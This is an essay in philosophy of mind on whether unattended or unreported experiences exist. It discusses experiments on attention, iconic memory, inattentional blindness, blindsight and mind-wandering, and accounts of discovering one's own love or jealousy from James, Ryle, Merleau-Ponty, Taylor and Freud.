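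Neither title seems to me to describe the evidence for a small effect fairly, since salience may itself be part of how a patch looks. If the effect is real, it gives us a reason not to infer how a thing looks unattended from how it looks when we attend to it. Even then, it lends little support to the idea that attention produces new elements, because the stripes were already in both patches, with the same tilt, and attention made them look slightly stronger.

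### Parts that nobody could ever find

Present-day panpsychists hold something like the mind-stuff theory. Many of them think that human experience is composed of the very simple experiences of particles, which go unnoticed. They must explain why a person looking at a blue wall finds nothing like billions of tiny experiences. They must also explain how the experiences of a few kinds of particle could make up all the colours, smells and pains there are.

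Roelofs answers that a person can have several experiences without being able to tell them apart. The elements are then "confused" for her, and a few basic qualities, confused in different proportions, might give her a great variety of blends. Sam Coleman, in *Mental Chemistry* (2012), also tried to show how simple qualities could combine into the qualities we know. Overtones are a helpful comparison for both accounts. If the guitar note had parts that the listener couldn't find at first, a feeling can contain more than the person having it can tell, and the smoothness of the blue doesn't prove that it is simple.

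The comparison is limited, because the listener finds the overtone after hearing it alone, whereas nobody can have a particle's experience alone or in different combinations. By James's principle, we could not pick out such elements even if they existed. That helps the panpsychist, since we should then expect not to find them. But it also means that introspection can never provide evidence for them, and Köhler's complaint applies to them in full. The panpsychist needs experiences to have parts that their owner could never distinguish, and hearing out an overtone shows at most that some experiences have parts their owner has not yet distinguished.

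Even if qualities could blend, another difficulty would remain. Each tiny experience presumably belongs to a subject, however simple, and the twelve men who each think of one word still have twelve points of view. Coleman came to regard this as the real obstacle. In *The Real Combination Problem* (2014), he argued that points of view can't combine into a larger one, and he proposed that the basic constituents of matter have qualities that no one experiences. Redness or sourness could then exist without anything feeling it. This proposal departs even further than Helmholtz did from the view that a feeling is exactly as its owner feels it.

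## Unattended experience, unconscious perception or brain activity alone

People who are reading usually give no thought to their shoes, but if someone mentions the shoes, they can easily feel the pressure on their toes and heels. They may or may not have felt it a minute earlier. According to the premise of unconsciousness, what a person has not singled out is in her mind unconsciously. If people feel their shoes all day without attending to them, the premise is false of shoes and may be false of the buzz in B. If they feel only what they attend to, the earlier pressure caused either an unconscious sensation or only activity in the nerves and brain.

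### The shoes and the refrigerator light

Schwitzgebel (2006), in *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?*, distinguishes a rich view of experience from a thin one. On the rich view, a person experiences sights, sounds and bodily feelings all at once, most of them outside her attention. On the thin view, she experiences only the one or few things she attends to. James held the rich view and wrote that we feel every change in the body "acutely or obscurely" the moment it occurs. Schwitzgebel objects that James's only support for this was that it seems right, and it doesn't seem right to everyone. The psychologist Julian Jaynes, for example, thought that while absorbed in his ideas he was rarely conscious even of where he was.

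The philosopher John Searle argued that we must already experience unattended things, because we can shift our attention to them. But our ability to do so shows only that the brain processes them beforehand. Advocates of the thin view point out that people fail to notice or remember what they don't attend to. This argument is just as weak, because a person may experience a voice in the background without following a word of it.

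Checking whether you feel your shoes doesn't show whether you felt them before you checked, since the checking may produce the feeling. Concluding that you felt them all along may be the same mistake a child makes when she thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever she opens the door.

Schwitzgebel tried to avoid this by taking people by surprise. In *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience?* (2007), he had 21 people wear an earpiece for three or four hours at a time during their ordinary activities. It beeped at an unpredictable moment, and they noted what they had been experiencing just before the beep. Some reported everything they could, while others reported only on vision, touch, the far right of their visual field, or the left foot. Schwitzgebel then questioned each person, usually on four separate days. If someone reported no visual experience, he asked whether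 a twin with no visual experience at all, not even of blackness, could have had exactly the same experience.

Eight of the thirteen people who reported on vision found some visual experience in every sample. The four who reported on the far right of their visual field found experience there less often, with a median of 63 per cent. The median for touch in general was about 77 per cent. The four who reported on the left foot found feeling there in 18, 80, 16 and 92 per cent of their samples.

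If these answers are accurate, both views are wrong as people usually state them. Every participant finished the study with a view somewhere between the two. Eleven had started out favouring the rich view and ten the thin one, but their expectations predicted their answers only weakly, so they seem to have kept an open mind.

But the answers may not be accurate. When Schwitzgebel tried the beeper himself, he sometimes closed his eyes at the beep and recalled a black street with green trees to his left. He couldn't be sure whether he was remembering his experience of the street or just the street. If his participants confused the two, they reported too much. They may also have reported too little, because people almost immediately forget things they are not attending to. The man who felt his left foot 92 per cent of the time usually felt it only as a small part of a general sense of how his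 body was placed. The two people with the lowest figures might have had the same sense and not counted it, or they might have had no such sense.

Schwitzgebel tentatively concluded that experience is at least as rich as his participants said, but he admitted having no good answer to the worry about the street and the trees. He also found the middle view, that we experience some unattended things but not others, awkward in theory. Psychologists already distinguish what we attend to from what we merely respond to, and experience could be limited to the first or include both. On the middle view, something else must determine which unattended things we experience, and nobody has shown what it is.

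### Twelve symbols in a twentieth of a second

The beeper study depends on what people remember about a moment just past. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, found a way to test such memories without asking people to report everything they remember. People who look at a brief flash of letters often insist that they saw more than they can report. Sperling flashed cards for a twentieth of a second. The hardest had twelve letters and numbers, in three rows of four. When he asked his five observers to write down everything, they got an average of 4.3 symbols right.

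Sperling then asked for only one row. A high, middle or low tone, which began as the light went off, told the observer whether to write the top, middle or bottom row. She now got about three of the four symbols right. Since she could not know in advance which row he would ask for, Sperling treated that row as a random sample of the symbols available to her. He multiplied by three and estimated that 9.1 of the twelve were available when the tone sounded. They did not stay available for long. When the tone came a second after the light went off, she got 38 per cent of the row right, or between four and five symbols for the whole card, which was hardly more than she could report without a tone.

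The philosopher Ned Block took this as evidence that people experience more than they can report. In a 1995 paper he claimed that the observers experience all or almost all the letters at once, "not just as blurry or vague letters, but as specific letters". The observers can hold only about four in mind long enough to write them down, and the rest fade. If he is right, a person can consciously experience something that she has not singled out and could not report, and the premise of unconsciousness fails.

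Sperling's multiplication gives the amount of information the observer had. Block concludes that she experienced nine letters. As Phillips points out in *Perception and Iconic Memory* (2011), this requires assuming that an observer who heard the high tone and saw the top row clearly would have experienced that row in the same way if she had heard the low tone. That assumption may be false, even though the letters had gone before the tone began, because later events sometimes affect how earlier ones look. A shape that appears shortly after another can make the first one invisible, an effect psychologists call backward masking. In one experiment that Phillips describes, people tried to see the tilt of a line that appeared for a twentieth of a second, followed by a picture that looks like either a vase or two faces. When they saw the part of the picture covering the line's position as background,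 it interfered most with seeing the tilt if it appeared about 600 milliseconds after the line.

Sounds can also affect sight, as when a sound at the right moment makes two moving dots seem to bounce off each other. The tone in Sperling's experiment helps only if it comes within about 300 milliseconds, and Phillips suggests that it may then help determine which letters the observer sees as particular letters. She would experience only four or five of them on any trial, and the tone would affect which ones. Block could reply that she saw them all and forgot most of them before she could write them down. Phillips says that to use the experiment as evidence, Block has to show that this explanation is better than Phillips's own, not just that it is possible.

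James Stazicker suggested in 2011 that the observer might experience all twelve symbols, but not definitely enough to see which letters they are. Similarly, someone can see that a page is covered in print without seeing which words are on it. On this view, the tone makes one row more definite, and all three rows were never equally definite at the same moment. In 2018 he added that experiments of this kind can't establish that there is experience without access, as Block wants them to. A report is evidence that a person experienced something only if she had access to it, and combining three such reports doesn't change that.

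Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett went further in 2011. They imagined a patient whose brain areas for colour work normally but are cut off from the areas he uses to think, remember and speak. He says sincerely that he sees no colour. No possible observation could support or refute a theorist who insisted that he has colour experiences he can't access. They concluded that science can't study experience apart from everything it enables a person to do. They would say that the letters an observer never accesses in Sperling's experiment are unconscious.

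Cohen and Dennett are right that the theorist could not test her claim on the patient alone. But someone who says that the patient has no experience of colour can't test that on him alone either, as with Köhler's complaint about unnoticed sensations. Stazicker's suggestion seems the most natural description of what the observers say. Their insistence that they saw more than they could report is good evidence that the rest of the card did not look blank, but much weaker evidence that they saw a particular F or K in every place.

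Phillips accepted that his explanation didn't work for later experiments, in which the cues came too late. But he argued (Phillips 2015) that these experiments still show only how much people store, unless we add a contentious assumption about which of the stored items they experience. Without that assumption, he thought, we are left with naive introspection, as we were at the start of the dispute about shoes.

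### Seeing something after it has gone

Phillips suggested that a cue can affect what people experience of something that has already gone. Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013), in *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception*, tested a similar idea. They showed people a single patch of stripes on the left or right of a screen, so faint that people often missed it. After the patch had gone, a cue drew attention either to where it had been or to the opposite side, without giving any information about the stripes' tilt. People then judged the tilt and rated how well they had seen the stripes. When the cue came on the correct side, even 400 milliseconds after the patch, they judged the tilt more accurately and more often said they had seen something.

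There are at least three explanations of the cue's effect. The cue may have turned an unconscious perception into a conscious one, as James's opponents might have said. Or the person may have faintly experienced the stripes when they appeared, and the cue may have kept her from forgetting them. Or the patch may have left a trace in the visual areas of her brain that was not a sensation of any kind, and attention may have produced her first experience of the stripes from that trace. Her reports would be the same in all three cases.

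Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tested whether late cues only improve memory. They asked people to reproduce the tilt of the patch and measured how far each answer was from the correct tilt. If the cue merely sharpened a memory, the answers should have been more exact. Their analysis suggested instead that people made fewer random guesses, while their other answers were no more exact. They concluded that the cue brought more of the patches into consciousness. But someone who has completely forgotten a faint experience also has to guess, so a cue that prevented such forgetting would also reduce guesses without making anyone more exact. The analysis also assumes that guesses and real memories produce separate kinds of answer, but very weak memories might produce errors that look like guesses.

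*Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* compares the different predictions that two theories of consciousness make about these cues. If a person becomes conscious of something when her brain broadcasts the information widely, a late cue could bring an unseen patch into consciousness. If early activity in the visual areas determines whether she becomes conscious of it, a late cue should make no difference to what she sees. The results therefore seem to favour the broadcasting theory, especially since sounds work as cues too. But a defender of the early theory can say that the cue affects only what people remember seeing.

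Late cues also work for speech. In *Retrospective Cueing Mediates Flexible Conscious Access to Past Spoken Words*, people heard different words in each ear and attended to one ear for a task. A cue that came after a word in the other ear could help them catch that word when they would otherwise have missed it. This suggests another way to explain Leibniz's example of someone who notices a noise just after it stops. Perhaps she first hears it, or at least first hears it consciously, when it is already over.

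Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues argue in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026) that people can become conscious of a written word even after its sensory trace has gone. If so, the late experience can't reveal the original sensation, since by then nothing is left of how the word looked. This would favour the view that the experience is created rather than revealed, at least for words. An unconscious state could still exist in the meantime, but it would represent which word it was and would not be a hidden visual sensation.

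### What people can say about a line they did not notice

People can also miss things that are neither faint nor brief. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted passes in a film of a basketball game, and about half of them failed to notice a woman in a gorilla suit who walked through the players. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Mack and Rock, who coined the term, concluded that there is no conscious perception without attention. They relied on people's answering "no" when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. But people may say no because they aren't sure, or because they don't want the experimenter to think they were neglecting their task.

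Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this on about 25,000 people. In their first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared for a fifth of a second near the edge of the display. Of the 374 people whose answers they analysed, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told these 107 people that there had been a line and asked whether it was on the left or the right. The 107 answered correctly 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

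This figure is for the whole group, and it would be the same if about 27 per cent of the 107 people knew where the line had been and the others guessed. So perhaps a minority saw the line but were too cautious to say so, and the rest saw nothing. In a larger experiment, Nartker and colleagues therefore asked people how confident they were that they had noticed nothing. Even the 204 who were highly confident did better than chance as a group, though less well than people who were unsure. A highly confident "no" is unlikely to be only caution, but some of these people may still have seen nothing.

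To measure caution, the experimenters also needed people who had nothing unusual to notice. In their last experiment, a coloured shape moved across the screen for five seconds while people counted how often some white squares bounced off the edges. For a quarter of the people, no shape appeared. About 71 per cent of those who had a shape on the screen said they had noticed something, as did about 7 per cent of those who did not. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such answers, uses these two proportions to separate sensitivity from bias. If H is the first proportion and F the second, then

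d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, is zero if people say yes equally often whether or not there is a shape. Bias, c, is zero if they have no general preference for yes or no, and positive if they prefer no. Here d′ was 2.01 and c was 0.45. With the same sensitivity and no bias, about 84 per cent would have noticed the shape by their own account, and about 16 per cent would have said yes when there was none.

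People in this experiment who said they hadn't noticed the shape were still slightly better than chance at identifying its colour and form, though not which side it had been on. Effects of this size mean that someone with no preference between the two answers would be right about 52 per cent of the time on colour and 55 per cent on form. With so many participants, this is unlikely to be luck, but most of those who denied noticing the shape could tell the experimenters almost nothing about it.

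Nartker and colleagues think that when a healthy person deliberately answers a question about what something looked like, and does better than chance, we should presume she was conscious of it. They think inattention makes experience fainter but does not remove it. They call this conclusion tentative, and accept that her answers could come from unconscious representations. We can't rule out either explanation by measuring bias, because bias is how much evidence people want before they say yes, and that evidence might be a faint experience or a brain state they did not experience. Schwitzgebel made a similar point about forced guesses in general, which he thought should not change the mind of anyone who holds the thin view.

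The follow-up question may also have worked like one of the late cues. By telling people there had been a red line, the experimenters may have led some of them to use a trace they had never experienced. *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness* (Rensink, 2025) still lists as unresolved whether people in these experiments fail to experience the object or experience it and then forget it.

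### Blindsight and hidden numbers

In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation. D.B. said he saw nothing in a large area to his left. When the experimenters persuaded him to guess, he could point to lights there quite accurately and usually tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. He was surprised to learn how well he had done. Weiskrantz called this blindsight, and many psychologists and philosophers regard it as the best example of unconscious perception. D.B. was far more accurate than the people who missed the red line, and he denied seeing anything on trial after trial, although he knew there was something to see.

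Ian Phillips, who also worked on the experiments with the red line, argued in 2021 that blindsight is faint and abnormal conscious vision. Patients sometimes say they have a feeling that something is there, or that it is smooth or jagged. Their experience may be so unlike ordinary sight that they don't want to call it seeing. They are also cautious, as most people are when unsure, and they can be cautious when asked whether they saw anything, but not when they must choose between left and right. If so, what they say and what they can do differ partly because they are answering two different kinds of question.

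Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey had tried to rule out this explanation in 1997. They tested another patient, G.Y., with the same stimulus in two ways. In one test he said on each trial whether something was there, and in the other he chose which of two intervals contained it. His sensitivity, measured separately from his bias, was higher when he had to choose between intervals. For people with normal sight it was about the same in both tests. So G.Y. was not simply too cautious, but he might have been inconsistent. If his standard for saying yes varied from trial to trial, he would seem less sensitive in the first test than he was. The second test would not have this problem, because choosing between two intervals doesn't depend on such a standard.

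Phillips also argued against Block in particular, who accepts both unconscious perception and experience that exceeds report. If people can experience letters that they can't report, a patient who can't report a light might be experiencing it too. So Block needs some reason besides the failure to report for attributing experience to Sperling's observers but not to D.B. One difference is that Sperling's observers insist that they saw more than they can list, while D.B. insists that he saw nothing. But Phillips's explanation is meant to account for that denial.

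Block replies in part that the evidence doesn't come only from patients or only from their reports. In a 2006 experiment by Yi Jiang and colleagues, people looked at flashing patterns with one eye while the other eye received a picture of a nude on one side and a scrambled picture on the other. The patterns kept people from seeing either picture, and they did no better than chance when they had to say which side the nude was on. Even so, the nude affected where they attended. Heterosexual men did better at a task on the side where a picture of a woman had been hidden, and worse on the side where a picture of a man had been. Caution about reporting can't easily explain this, because people had to choose a side even if they were unsure.

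Researchers have obtained similar results with backward masking. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to decide as quickly as possible whether a number was larger or smaller than five. They flashed another number just before it, for about four hundredths of a second, between strings of random letters. People answered faster if the hidden number was on the same side of five as the visible one, although in separate tests they could hardly tell whether there had been a hidden number. Schwitzgebel notes that psychologists have long disagreed about such experiments. Critics suspect that the tests of what people can see are less sensitive than the measures of what influences them, so people may see a little of what the tests count as unseen.

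Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied to Phillips in 2021 that it doesn't matter very much if some patients have a little experience. In many cases they have far less than a person with normal sight would have if she performed equally well, and this gap needs an explanation. Their point seems right, and it weakens Phillips's case. If D.B.'s experience is too faint to account for how well he points to a light, then a process that he doesn't experience is also helping him. This leaves open whether that process is an unconscious perception or only activity in his brain.

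### What would make the process mental

James would have called it activity in the brain, or perhaps attributed it to a second consciousness, as he did with hypnotised subjects. His opponents would have called it an idea. They could agree about every measurement and still disagree about this, so we need a standard other than consciousness for what counts as mental.

The suggestion that a process is mental if it carries information is far too broad. A tree's rings carry information about its age, and the membrane in the inner ear carries information about overtones, but few people would say that either perceives anything. That criterion would also make the premise of discrimination trivially true, because nobody can tell two sounds apart unless some information about the difference reaches their brain.

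If we also required the information to guide what someone does, D.B.'s process would qualify because it guides his hand to the light, but so would the process that narrows our pupils in bright light. The philosopher Tyler Burge proposed a stricter test. In his view, a perceptual system represents the world if it can keep track of a feature of an object while the object's effects on the senses change, for example by registering the same size whether the object is near or far. The process that narrows our pupils doesn't do this. A system might pass the test without its owner being conscious of anything, and Burge accepts that there are unconscious perceptions. But he also requires that the perception belong to the whole individual, not just to part of her visual system. Phillips uses this requirement to argue against Block. A hidden nude may pull a man's attention much as a puff of air makes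 him blink, in which case it would be wrong to say that *he* saw it.

The most demanding standard is that the information must be able to serve as one of the person's own reasons. As far as the experiments show, D.B. would fail it, since he pointed at the light because the experimenters had asked him to guess. As Block noted in 1995, a thirsty patient with a glass of water in the blind part of his view doesn't reach for it on his own initiative. Seeing the glass in the ordinary way would have given him a reason to reach. The person who answers faster after a hidden number doesn't treat that number as a reason either. By this standard, much of what psychologists call unconscious perception is not yet part of anyone's mental life, although it helps determine what becomes part of it.

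James's choice between a conscious idea and a bare brain process looks incomplete to people who accept a less demanding standard. Two patients with different injuries might both point to a light on the left, with different cells active in their brains. If we describe only the cells, we leave out what the patients have in common, that something in each of them represents a light on the left. This explains why both point in the same direction, and why both would point in the wrong direction if it represented the light's position wrongly. Those who accept unconscious representations agree that the process takes place in the brain, but they think it is also a representation, just as an unopened letter is both ink on paper and a message.

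James's defenders can accept most of this, including that it is often useful to describe a brain process by what it helps a person do. But the letter is a message only because somebody wrote it and somebody could read it. A psychologist who knows where the light is and watches the patient point may be reading her own knowledge into his brain, which is a version of the psychologist's fallacy. Searle defended a similar view in the 1990s. He held that an unconscious mental state is, at the time, only a state of the brain, and that we may call it mental only if it could in principle cause a conscious thought or experience with the same content. On his view, a man's belief that Paris is in France is still mental while he sleeps, but processes in early vision that nobody could ever bring to consciousness are not.

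The reply about the letter has some force, but it doesn't show that a representation must be conscious. An animal's brain can use information about where its food is without a reader, and it can be wrong about the food whether or not a psychologist is watching. Searle's view also has a surprising consequence: if a late cue could have made someone conscious of the faint stripes, he might have to say that the trace of the stripes was mental, even if no cue came and she never saw them.

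Like the patients, the woman who tells "bat" from "pat" has information in her brain that guides what she does but isn't one of her reasons. The information is about when the speaker's voice started, and it helps her hand over the right object. If someone asks why she thinks he wants the bat, she will say that she heard him say "bat", and she could not mention the timing of his voice. By Burge's standard she may have an unconscious perception, if her hearing keeps track of the consonant across different speakers and speeds, but by the standard of reasons she has only a brain process and a conscious experience of a word. James's opponents can reasonably choose the first description, which gives them an unconscious mental state, though not an unconscious sensation of the buzz.

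## Discovering that one is in love, bored or jealous

Learning about the buzz in B doesn't change how the woman's larynx works, but a man who decides that he has been in love for weeks will probably feel and act differently because of it. He may phone the person that evening, and what he feels afterwards is then poor evidence of what he felt last month. Calling those weeks love is also an interpretation, and it could be wrong.

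### Five accounts of the same weeks

Suppose a man realises in March that he has been in love with a colleague since early February. In those weeks he joined a project she was working on, took a longer route home that passed her house, and was short-tempered on the day she cancelled lunch. If anyone had asked, he would have said he liked her. At least five accounts fit these facts, and they differ about what else was true of him in February.

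According to the tenth proof, in February the man already had the love he has now but did not experience it. James has his opponents call our feelings towards people "perfect wells of motivation, unconscious of itself". If they are right, nobody could have learned about his love by asking him then what he was feeling, even though it was guiding his walk home.

On James's own account, the man could have told her that he felt pleased when his colleague came in and flat when she left, though he might have put this down to sleeping well or badly. The feeling was conscious and complete in itself, but he had not called it love.

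In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle suggested a different approach, treating many words for motives and character as names for dispositions, or tendencies to act and feel in certain ways in certain circumstances. Ryle wrote that a vain man never feels vain. He feels sore when people ignore him and buoyant when they praise him, and he may be the last to see what these reactions have in common. Similarly, the man's being in love in February might consist in how he would have reacted if his colleague had fallen ill or introduced him to her husband. Neither happened, so he had little chance to find out. On a quiet afternoon he might have been in love while feeling nothing about her, just as glass is brittle when nobody is hitting it. Dispositions need some basis in the brain, but they don't require an unconscious feeling. Searle's view of unconscious mental states as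 states of the brain would suit this account. *Are there unconscious mental processes?* points out that he still accepts psychologists' need to talk about such states.

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty discusses a man who discovers that he is in love with a woman. The man had noticed all the facts that now prove his love. He was impatient before each meeting, bored while he waited and delighted when she came, but he had not put these things together. Looking back, he sees that his thoughts and actions had been turning towards her for months, yet he can't claim to have known all along what he has only just learned. Merleau-Ponty concludes that the love was a way of living that the man had not yet reflected on, rather than something hidden in his unconscious or an object that he was conscious of. If someone had interrupted him during those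 months, they would have found him thinking about lunch and how slowly the morning was going, rather than about a feeling of his.

This view is close to James's, but James would look for the man's love on a given day in what he felt that day. For Merleau-Ponty, the love is a pattern that takes weeks to form, so even a complete record of the man's momentary feelings would not reveal it until somebody saw how they fitted together. Merleau-Ponty also allowed that a man can sincerely but wrongly believe he is in love, as when he later discovers that he cared only for a woman's resemblance to someone else.

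Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, argued in *Self-Interpreting Animals* that the words people use to interpret their feelings partly make those feelings what they are. When a man comes to see his confused agitation as love, he begins to hope for different things from the woman, and his hopes are part of what he feels. Taylor accepted that some interpretations are wrong, because people can misunderstand and distort their feelings. But on his account, the man's feeling may not have been definite enough to count as either love or friendship before he interpreted it. Two men who felt alike at first might feel quite differently two months later because one had called his feeling love and the other had called it a passing fancy.

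Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), asked how an interpretation could have this power, since believing that one is in a state does not usually put one in it. He describes a patient whose analyst convinces her, on good evidence, that she feels someone close to her has betrayed her. When she asks herself whether that person did betray her, she may find that she doesn't think so. She then knows about her attitude only from evidence, as her analyst does. For Moran, people shape such attitudes mainly by making up their minds about what the attitudes concern. So if the man's feeling changed when he called it love, this may be because he was also deciding something about his colleague, such as that he wanted to spend his life with her.

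Some experimental evidence suggests that putting a feeling into words changes it. Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske (2012) had people who were afraid of spiders repeatedly approach a live tarantula, and some put their fear into words while doing so. When everyone faced a spider again a week later, the skin responses of those who had named their fear had fallen more than those of the others. This is another reason not to infer an earlier feeling from a later, named one. But the fear could have been definite before anyone named it, so the result doesn't establish Taylor's stronger claim.

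| Account | What the man had in February | What he could have reported if interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious feeling | The love he has now, but unfelt | No such feeling, even while he walked past her house |
| James | A conscious feeling that he had not named | Pleasure or restlessness |
| Dispositions | Tendencies to act and feel in certain ways | Perhaps nothing, unless something had just provoked a reaction |
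| Merleau-Ponty | A life already turning towards her | Thoughts of her and their next meeting |
| Taylor | A feeling that was not yet definitely love | Something confused that several words would fit |

Only the first account needs an unconscious mental state in the strict sense. The others are partly compatible with each other. The man may have had conscious feelings that he did not name, these may have formed a pattern he had not seen, and he may have had tendencies that nothing had yet brought out. When people say "I was in love by then", they seem to mean something like the pattern and the tendencies together, so the claim can be true of a week in which the man mostly felt tired.

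### Freud's case for unconscious motives

Jealousy is harder for James to explain than love, because a jealous man may have a reason not to find out that he is jealous. Suppose he writes a harsh review of a rival's work and sincerely believes he is harsh only because its statistics are weak. James could say that the man consciously felt jealous without naming the feeling. Freud thought that such a motive might be unconscious, and that the man might be unable to discover it just by paying attention.

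In *The Unconscious* (1915), Freud argued that we have to assume unconscious mental states because consciousness has too many gaps. Ideas occur to us and we don't know where they came from, we reach conclusions without knowing how, and at any moment nearly everything we remember is out of mind. Freud makes the same point in *Conscious, Unconscious, Preconscious*, where he says that conscious processes do not form unbroken series. He also thought the assumption was legitimate because we already make a similar one about other people when we infer from what they do that they have minds. As LacanOnline's *Reading ‘The Unconscious’* (2010) explains, Freud wanted us to treat any of our own acts that we can't connect with the rest of our mental life as if they were someone else's, and to explain them by the mental life we would attribute to that person.

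Freud saw that this comparison suggests a second consciousness rather than something unconscious. One of his replies was that we might then have to accept a third, a fourth, and so on without limit. Another was that the processes psychoanalysts find are too unlike ordinary consciousness to count as more of it.

James would fill the gaps as he filled Hamilton's missing link, with brain processes or forgotten conscious thoughts. Freud (1912), in *A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis*, replied to people who say that only a bodily disposition remains while a memory is out of mind. He thought they were leaving psychology and simply assuming that "mental" means "conscious". James had made much the same complaint about his opponents and their "deeper-lying entities". Neither complaint shows which explanation is true. Freud later admitted that arguing with philosophers about whether a latent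 idea is mental would lead only to a verbal dispute.

Freud's better evidence concerned ideas that seem to be active while they are unconscious. In 1889 he watched the French physician Hippolyte Bernheim hypnotise patients in Nancy. Nearly fifty years later, he described a demonstration in which a doctor tells a hypnotised patient to meet him on his return and hold an open umbrella over his head. The doctor leaves the ward, and when he comes back the patient, now awake, does as he was told. Asked why, the patient says with embarrassment that he thought the doctor would want to open the umbrella indoors because it was raining outside. Freud argued that since the patient's idea of the action had become active and conscious, it was hard to deny that the order had become active too, although it stayed unconscious.

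This argument, like the one about the longer walk home, appeals to what explains behaviour, but here the experimenter knows what the order was. The case is good evidence that the order affected the patient in a way he could not report. James could still attribute the effect to a split-off consciousness, and the patient might only have been going along with the hypnotist, as might the man who missed the stroke on the board.

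### What Freud conceded about feelings

Strictly speaking, Freud did not believe in unconscious feelings. According to LacanOnline, he held that a repressed idea continues to exist in the unconscious, whereas all that corresponds there to an unconscious feeling is "a potential beginning which is prevented from developing". He held that repression may leave a feeling as it is, turn it into anxiety or prevent it from developing at all. In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), he wrote that sensations and feelings are conscious from the start. He and James therefore agree more than one would expect. For Freud, whatever was unconscious in February was not yet the love that the man feels in March.

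People often feel an emotion fully without knowing what it is about. LacanOnline gives the example of someone who is furious about something trivial at work, when the real cause of his anger lies elsewhere. The harsh reviewer may likewise think that the statistics irritate him when the real cause is his rival's success. Only the irritation's connection with the rival would have to be unconscious, and James could reply that this connection is a fact about what caused the irritation.

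Freud also asked whether a repressed idea that becomes conscious is the same idea in a new state, or whether the mind now holds two records of it. He noticed that telling a patient what she has repressed usually does nothing for her symptoms, and compared it to handing out menus in a famine. This might suggest that there are two records, a new one from the analyst and an old one that stays unconscious until something connects them, but he pointed out that hearing about a thing differs from having experienced it, so the failure could have another explanation. In 1923 he suggested that an unconscious idea can become conscious when it connects with words. If so, the conscious idea includes something that the unconscious one lacked, and even someone who believes in unconscious ideas should be careful about calling the two identical.

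### A consciousness that one knows nothing about

Some of Freud's critics accepted what psychoanalysts had observed but believed that the "unconscious" thoughts were very faintly conscious, and that a person could make them fully conscious by paying enough attention. Freud answered in a footnote to *The Ego and the Id*. He compared the critics to someone who argues that because there are many degrees of light, there is no darkness. He also said that a consciousness of which one knows nothing seemed to him "a good deal more absurd than something mental that is unconscious".

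James can accept the point about darkness, since he allowed that there may be only a brain process where a conscious idea is missing. To refute him, Freud would have to show that the idea still exists when it is not conscious.

The charge of absurdity is ambiguous. A baby with a stomach ache feels pain but presumably has no thoughts about it, and in that sense does not know about it. This is not absurd. Freud might instead mean a feeling that its owner does not feel. James would agree that this is absurd, which is why he rejected unconscious feelings. The charge is a bigger problem for the buried selves that James found in hypnotised people, because the person who answers our questions feels nothing of what the buried self is supposed to feel.

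Freud added two observations from his practice, and these are harder to answer. He said that people find it extremely hard to attend to a repressed thought, and that when they succeed, it often seems so foreign that they immediately disown it. The man in March, by contrast, looks back over February and it all makes sense to him. If the reviewer had been consciously jealous all along and had lacked only the word, we might expect him to recognise the feeling when someone supplied the word.

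James could say that the reviewer is disowning a new thought, that he is jealous, and that people disown such thoughts for many reasons, for instance because they are humiliating or false. Freud considered his theory irrefutable because analysts had a technique for overcoming the resistance and making the thoughts conscious. But a patient who comes to agree with her analyst after months of treatment may have either discovered an old motive or accepted a suggestion, and Freud needed a way to tell which without relying on her agreement.

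An editor could test the reviewer by sending him several papers with the names removed, and others of the same quality with the names left on. If he is harsher on the rival only when he knows whose work it is, something about the rival is influencing him. That would be good evidence of a motive he denies, but we still would not know whether the motive was an unconscious idea or a conscious pang, felt each time he read the name, that he mistook for annoyance with the statistics.

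### Catching a wandering mind

Psychologists have tested whether people can have a conscious state without knowing that they have it. They call this knowledge meta-awareness. The usual example of someone who lacks it is a reader who turns several pages before realising that she has been thinking about supper. She was conscious of supper throughout, but she did not know that her mind had wandered.

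In *Lost in the Sauce*, Sayette, Reichle and Schooler (2009) studied how alcohol affects mind-wandering and people's ability to notice it. They gave 54 male social drinkers either vodka with cranberry juice or a placebo of flat tonic water and juice in a glass smeared with vodka. The men then read the opening chapters of *War and Peace* on a screen for up to half an hour, pressing a key whenever they caught themselves "zoning out". Every two to four minutes, unless they had just caught themselves, a tone and a message prompted them to report whether they were zoning out.

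Sayette and colleagues excluded four men who had understood very little of the text. Among the rest, those who had drunk alcohol said yes to 25 per cent of the probes, and the placebo group to 12 per cent. Yet the drinkers caught themselves slightly less often, 1.24 times on average against 1.48. Since the drinkers had said yes to the probes about 2.09 times as often, Sayette and colleagues calculated that they would have caught themselves about 3.09 times (1.48 × 2.09) if they had been as good at noticing as the placebo group. The difference between 3.09 and 1.24 was statistically significant.

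The figure of 3.09 is less exact than it looks, because the calculation treats the ratio between the groups as known. That ratio is quite uncertain, since the probes caught the average drinker zoning out only about one and a half times and the average sober man less than once. Some of the men may also have known that their minds were wandering and not bothered to press the key. But the main point does not depend on alcohol. Even the sober men were zoning out at about one probe in eight, and in an earlier study probes caught students zoning out 14 to 22 per cent of the time.

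In *The effects of cannabis on mind-wandering*, people reported more mind-wandering when their response times had varied more in the trials just before the report, whether or not they were using cannabis. Their attention had therefore probably slipped before anyone asked about it. This is some evidence against the idea that asking about an experience produces it, as checking on one's shoes may produce the feeling of them.

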